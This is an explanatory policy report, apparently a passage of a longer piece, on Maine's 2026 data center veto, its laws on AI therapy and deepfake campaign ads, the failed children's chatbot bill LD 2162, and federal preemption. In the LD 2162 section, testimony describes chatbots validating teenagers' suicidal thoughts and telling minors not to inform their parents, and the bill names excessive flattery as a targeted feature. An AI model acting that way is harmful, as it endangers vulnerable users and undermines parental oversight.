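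Those letters are weaker evidence of local enthusiasm than they appear. Emails obtained by the Bangor Daily News show that the developer solicited letters of support to give Mills "cover" for the veto (O'Connor, 2026, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover' for key veto*). The support may still be sincere, but the letters did not arrive independently. The job figures are also forecasts, and 100 permanent jobs would replace only part of the hundreds lost in the mill's decline.

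Supporters of the bill wanted rules in place before construction began. Sen. Mark Lawrence, a Democrat from York, argued that Maine needed time to "absorb and understand" the effects (Budion, 2026, *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*). After the veto, Sachs conceded that it might protect the Jay project but warned of serious consequences for ratepayers, the grid and the environment (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*). The Maine State Chamber of Commerce had asked for the veto.

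Mills had a good case for treating Jay differently, since a project that reuses an industrial site may need fewer new power lines than one built from scratch. Her reasons did not apply to large data centers elsewhere in Maine, but she could not sign only part of the bill. Jay was also among the most advanced projects, so exempting it might have let one of the first large data centers go ahead before the state had finished its rules. Amendment B was a reasonable compromise that would have let the Jay developers build if they proved to the commission what Mills said about their project.

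Legislators had tried and failed to add an exemption during the debate, according to *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban* (Budion, 2026). Overriding the veto required two thirds of each chamber. With the same turnout as on April 14, supporters would have been 15 votes short in the House and two short in the Senate. Supporters lined the State House halls to press for an override, but the veto stood.

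### What Maine did instead

On the day of the veto, Mills signed LD 713, which excludes data centers from the state's business development tax incentives. Five days later she created the Maine Data Center Advisory Council by executive order. It has much the same job as the council in the vetoed bill, but developers can apply for permits while it works. In State of Maine's *Executive Order 5* (2026), Mills cited forecasts that New England would see limited large-scale development compared with other regions, which would make a pause less urgent, though she acknowledged growing interest in building there.

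The council has 17 members, including state officials, utility executives, a union representative and an environmental advocate, according to the Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. Mills also told the energy department to work with the Public Utilities Commission on protecting other electricity customers. If a utility builds expensive lines for a data center that later closes or uses less power than planned, those customers could have to pay for them. The department wrote to the commission on May 20, and the commission opened a proceeding to gather information on how large data centers connect to the grid.

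Mainebiz's *Maine data center council powers up for first meeting* reported that Sanford had paused data center development for 91 days and that Westbrook and Brunswick were considering local moratoriums.

In November the owner of the Jay mill applied for state permits, more than two months before the council's final report was due. The bill's supporters had wanted to prevent this order of events. The day after the application, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree, who had run the policy office that staffed the AI task force, said that Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers, as Valigra (2026) reported in *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn't be data center 'testing ground'*.

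The council released its draft report in the first days of December 2026 and invited public comment. The draft called for thorough protections for the environment, energy and the economy, according to *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections against data centers* (Budion, 2026). The proposed rules would also remove several incentives that developers often seek, according to *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* (Shepherd, 2026). The final report is due on January 29, 2027, and Pingree and the new Legislature will decide whether to turn its recommendations into law.

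## The AI bills of 2026 and the dispute over federal preemption

Maine enacted two AI laws in the same legislative session in which Governor Mills vetoed the data center moratorium bill. One limits the use of AI in mental health therapy, and the other requires a notice on campaign ads that contain misleading images or recordings of candidates. Both took effect on July 29, 2026, the date the Maine Legislature gives for that session's non-emergency laws. A third bill, meant to keep children away from humanlike chatbots, won votes in both chambers but never became law. Meanwhile, members of Congress and President Trump were trying to limit states' power to regulate AI.

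### AI in therapy

Rep. Amy Kuhn, the sponsor of the chatbot disclosure law, also sponsored LD 2082. Mills signed it on April 13, according to the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Legislature's official summary describes a ban on offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Researchers may still test AI treatments in studies that follow federal protections for human subjects. A company that breaks the rule violates the Unfair Trade Practices Act.

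Licensed therapists may use AI only as an assistant. It can schedule appointments, send reminders and handle billing. It can't engage in any therapeutic communication with clients, and a therapist has to review any treatment plan it drafts. MaineIT also requires a human in the loop when state employees use AI. Under the bill as Kuhn presented it in February, a therapist would also need the client's explicit permission before using AI for records or session notes, according to Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*.

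Sweetser, a mental health organization with several centers in Maine, already uses one such tool, Eleos, to transcribe sessions. Its chief program officer told the Sun Journal that this lets therapists pay attention to the client instead of typing. Stacy Whitcomb-Smith, president of the Maine Psychological Association, opposed the bill because it could restrict helpful uses in assessment and diagnosis, and because psychologists already follow a professional code of ethics. The law may add little to that code for licensed psychologists, but the code does not bind a company that sells an AI therapist and employs no psychologists.

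House Democrats overstated the bill's effect when they promised in their announcement that it would stop chatbots such as ChatGPT from replacing in-person therapists. The law restricts what people may offer as therapy, so someone who describes panic attacks to ChatGPT breaks no rule, and OpenAI probably doesn't either unless it presents ChatGPT as therapy. It is less clear whether an app advertised as "a friend who helps with your anxiety" is offering therapy, and a court might have to decide.

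The licensing boards must write detailed rules for therapists, and the Legislature has to approve them before they become final. The rules are unlikely to be final before 2027.

Another health bill, LD 1301, would have prohibited the use of AI in denying health insurance claims. It failed in committee.

### Notices on misleading campaign ads

Kuhn's other successful bill, LD 517, covers paid political ads that show a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, in a way likely to deceive a reasonable person. It also covers ads with images or recordings altered enough to give a materially different impression of the candidate. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 335, L.D. 517* requires these ads to carry a fixed notice that their sound, video or images have been "manipulated or altered". Satire, parody and minor edits such as captions are exempt.

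The definition does not mention AI, so it covers misleading splices made with ordinary editing software as well as deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI). The notice does not mention AI or identify which part of the ad is false.

The penalty can reach 500% of what the sponsor spent on the ad, compared with 100% for most other disclosure violations. The state's ethics commission may waive the fine for other missing disclosures if the sponsor corrects the ad within ten days, but not for this one. Broadcasters and newspapers are liable only if they knew that a paid ad contained altered material.

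The Maine Ethics Commission's *Disclosure Statements for Misleading Candidate Images* (2026), issued that August, explains when the rule applies. An ad needs the notice if it openly urges people to vote for or against a candidate, or if it names or shows a candidate between Labor Day and the general election or in the last 28 days before a primary. On television, the letters must be at least 4% of the picture's height and stay up for at least four seconds. A deepfake that someone posts online for free needs no notice, however many people share it.

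Kuhn argued that unlabeled deepfakes could make voters doubt even real recordings. Jonathan Wayne, the commission's executive director, took no position on the bill but preferred a disclaimer to a ban, which would have raised more serious constitutional concerns. In *Testimony of Jonathan Wayne* (2026), he warned that the commission may struggle to determine who made an anonymous ad or whether anyone paid for it.

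The bill divided the parties much more than the chatbot disclosure law had. PolicyRisk lists votes of 73–65 in the House and 20–14 in the Senate, and The Maine Wire (2026) reported that the Senate split strictly along party lines. The Maine Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, said the law threatened free speech and that existing laws could deal with deception.

An April 2026 ad by the National Republican Senatorial Committee used an AI-generated video and voice of Graham Platner, then a Democratic candidate for US Senate, reading Reddit posts he had written years earlier. The ad carried a disclosure in a corner of the screen, although Maine's law was not yet in force. Ron Schmidt, a political scientist at the University of Southern Maine, told the Bangor Daily News (2026) that viewers might still take the video for real. It is unclear whether a state campaign law would cover an ad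 about a federal race, and the commission's guidance does not mention federal candidates.

### The bill on children and chatbots

LD 2162 was more ambitious than either new law. Rep. Lori Gramlich, a Democrat from Old Orchard Beach, introduced it in January 2026 with eight cosponsors, one of them Republican. The bill, *An Act to Regulate and Prevent Children's Access to Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Maine Legislature, 2026), would have required companies to keep anyone under 18 from using chatbots with "human-like features". These included claiming to have feelings, encouraging emotional attachment, praising users excessively to win their favor, and impersonating a real person. They would also have had to keep minors away from AI companions, which are designed to form a lasting bond with the user.

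Other parts of the bill applied to users of every age. They would have required companies to have systems for detecting and responding to users who said they intended to harm themselves or others, and to keep only the personal information they needed.

Gramlich argued mainly that chatbots simulate empathy without clinical judgment. In her *Testimony of Rep. Lori K. Gramlich presenting LD 2162* (2026), she described cases in which teenagers told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and it validated them, and others in which a chatbot reportedly told minors not to inform their parents. She also said that more than 70% of teenagers report using chatbots for companionship, which indicates possible exposure rather than harm, but she didn't name the survey.

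The Maine State Chamber of Commerce supported the bill's goal but opposed the bill. In *Testimony of Ashley Luszczki*, Luszczki (2026) argued for the Chamber that the definition of "human-like features" was vague enough to cover ordinary customer service bots, and that businesses would have to check every user's age or withdraw the tools. The Chamber wanted Maine to regulate only AI companions, as defined in a New York law.

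On this point the bill was better than the Chamber suggested. It exempted generic politeness and neutral offers of help, and a company could have given a plainer version of its chatbot to anyone who hadn't verified their age. A shop whose bot only tracked parcels would have had little reason to ask for identification.

The Chamber's privacy objection was stronger. A company offering humanlike features would have needed "reasonable" age verification, which might well have meant collecting government identification, even though the same bill required companies to collect as little information as possible. Gramlich promised an amendment to strengthen data protection and clarify definitions.

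The Chamber also opposed letting families sue and wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. A child could have recovered between $100 and $750 per incident, or actual damages if those were higher, and families could have brought class actions. If 1,000 children each had one incident, the company could have owed up to $750,000 without anyone proving a financial loss. The attorney general could have sought fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional.

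### Why LD 2162 died

The bill came close to passing. According to LegiScan's *An Act to Regulate and Prevent Children's Access to Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, the Senate voted 20–14 on April 9 to accept an amended version, and the House voted 104–43 the same day to enact it. On April 13 the Senate put it on the Special Appropriations Table, a holding list for bills that still need funding. It was still there when the Legislature adjourned on April 29.

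One obstacle was that the bill was an emergency measure, so it needed two thirds of all elected members in each chamber. The House met that threshold, but the 35-seat Senate would have needed 24 votes, four more than the bill received there on April 9. Supporters could have tried to remove the emergency clause and pass the bill by a simple majority, with a later effective date.

The other obstacle was money. The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for Bill as Amended by Committee Amendment* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost nothing until fiscal year 2027–28, and then $437,081, mostly for an assistant attorney general with expertise in AI. This is modest, but bills on the table compete for whatever money is left in the budget. *The bills lawmakers quietly killed during Maine's latest legislative session* (Davis, 2026) reported that only 70 of the 264 bills placed there became law.

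No public explanation establishes which obstacle mattered more, but the lack of a two-thirds majority probably did, since the bill would have cost nothing in the current budget. The Senate never took a final vote to reject the bill, and the next Legislature could take up the idea again.

### Federal attempts to limit state AI laws

Maine passed these laws during a long argument over federal preemption, which is when Congress or a federal agency displaces state law. In 2025 a provision in President Trump's budget bill would have barred state and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. More than 260 state legislators signed a letter against it, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. Many state officials, including attorneys general, argued that states had acted because Congress had not set basic safeguards.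 The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

Republican leaders soon revived the idea and looked for another bill to attach it to. On November 25, 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General wrote to congressional leaders on behalf of 36 attorneys general from both parties, including Maine's. They represented 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They argued that a broad federal ban would stop states from responding quickly to new risks such as scams and harmful conversations with children. Their examples of useful state laws included mandatory disclosure of AI interactions, which Maine's chatbot law requires.

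Trump then signed an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. An order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, but this one directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. It also directed agencies to consider withholding some federal grants, including part of a broadband program, from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. It is unclear whether Maine has lost any money as a result.

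The next attempt at federal preemption was narrower. In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate models after companies deploy them and apply general laws, such as those against fraud, to AI.

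The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation organized a letter opposing the draft. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed it, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. Press coverage did not name any signers from Maine, which may be one of the eight states that had none.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state rules slow innovation and make it harder for the United States to compete with other countries. The argument is persuasive for rules on how models are built. A developer normally trains a model once for the whole country, so if two states imposed incompatible rules on training data, it might have to follow the stricter rule everywhere or train twice. The strictest state would then in effect set national policy for people who never voted for its lawmakers.

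The argument is weaker for rules about how businesses use AI. Maine, California and Utah have different chatbot disclosure rules, but a company can usually satisfy all three by adding a clear notice to every chat. States can also reduce the differences themselves by copying one another's rules. The Chamber of Commerce, for example, asked Maine to adopt New York's definition of an AI companion.

Opponents of the 2026 draft mainly object that it would remove state protections without replacing them with a federal framework. The lawmakers who signed the June letter also warned that technology companies would use the ban in court against laws it was never meant to cover. They compared the situation with social media, where in their view companies had been left to write their own rules. These objections leave room for a national standard, but they are reasons to write it before taking power away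 from the states and to define "development" carefully.

### Who speaks for Maine?

No single official speaks for Maine on federal preemption. Attorney General Aaron Frey's office joined the November 2025 letter, but the Legislature elects Maine's attorney general, who does not answer to the governor, so the letter is evidence only of Frey's position. Governor Mills signed both of Kuhn's 2026 AI bills, which shows that she was willing to regulate AI but doesn't establish what she thinks Congress should do.

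Maine's senators, Republican Susan Collins and independent Angus King, both voted to remove the ten-year ban in 2025, as did every other senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Either could still support a shorter or narrower ban. Collins's campaign told the Bangor Daily News in April 2026 that she thought AI-generated political ads should carry clear labels, but didn't say whether states or Congress should require them.

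Maine's two House members, Democrats Chellie Pingree and Jared Golden, voted against the budget bill when the House passed it with the ban included. The bill was mainly about taxes, spending and health care, so their votes are weak evidence of their views on AI.

### What preemption would do to Maine's laws

A ban on state rules for model development probably wouldn't affect the chatbot disclosure law, because a business can comply by adding a line of text without changing the model. The ten-year ban proposed in 2025 was a bigger threat because it covered state regulation of AI in general, though Maine could still have argued that its law is not specific to AI.

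The state's rules for its own agencies are probably the safest from federal preemption, which normally limits how a state regulates private businesses, not how it manages its own staff. Trump's order also asked for a national AI law that would not override states' rules on their own purchase and use of AI.

The table gives the likely effect of each ban, judging from its reported scope.

| Maine measure | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation (2025) | Three-year ban on state rules for model development (2026 draft) |
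|---|---|---|
| Chatbot disclosure law | At risk, at least for bots that use AI | Probably unaffected |
| LD 2082 on therapy | Limits on AI at risk; the general licensing rule is safer | Probably unaffected |
| LD 517 on campaign ads | Less exposed, since it covers any kind of alteration | Probably unaffected |
| LD 2162, had it passed as introduced | At risk | Open to challenge |
| MaineIT's policy for state agencies | Probably unaffected | Probably unaffected |

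LD 2162 shows why the line between development and use is hard to draw. It would have regulated companies that operate or distribute chatbots, which seems like a rule about use, but the Chamber of Commerce warned that those companies might need separate models for children, with different training. A developer could have used the same point to argue that the law regulated how it built its models.

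### After the November elections

Mills could not run again because of term limits. Democrat Hannah Pingree defeated Republican Bobby Charles in the race to succeed her, according to the Associated Press's *Democrat Hannah Pingree wins election for governor in Maine* (2026). Pingree's earlier work with the AI task force and her caution about the Jay data center don't show where she stands on federal preemption. As governor, she will have direct authority over MaineIT and its policy, and any new version of LD 2162 that passes will go to her for approval.

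Maine's delegation in Washington will also change, because Troy Jackson, a Democrat and former president of the Maine Senate, defeated Collins. He had 53.8% of the first-choice votes counted by the next morning (Hutchinson, 2026, *Initial results from Maine's November 2026 RCV elections*). Jackson had entered the race after Platner, the original nominee, withdrew (Viviani, 2026, *Troy Jackson defeats Susan Collins in Maine Senate race*). His victory added to a new Democratic majority in the U.S. Senate.

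Jackson's party is an unreliable guide to his vote on preemption, because Republican attorneys general signed the letter against a federal ban and a Democrat helped write the 2026 draft. If Congress does not pass the Great American AI Act before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
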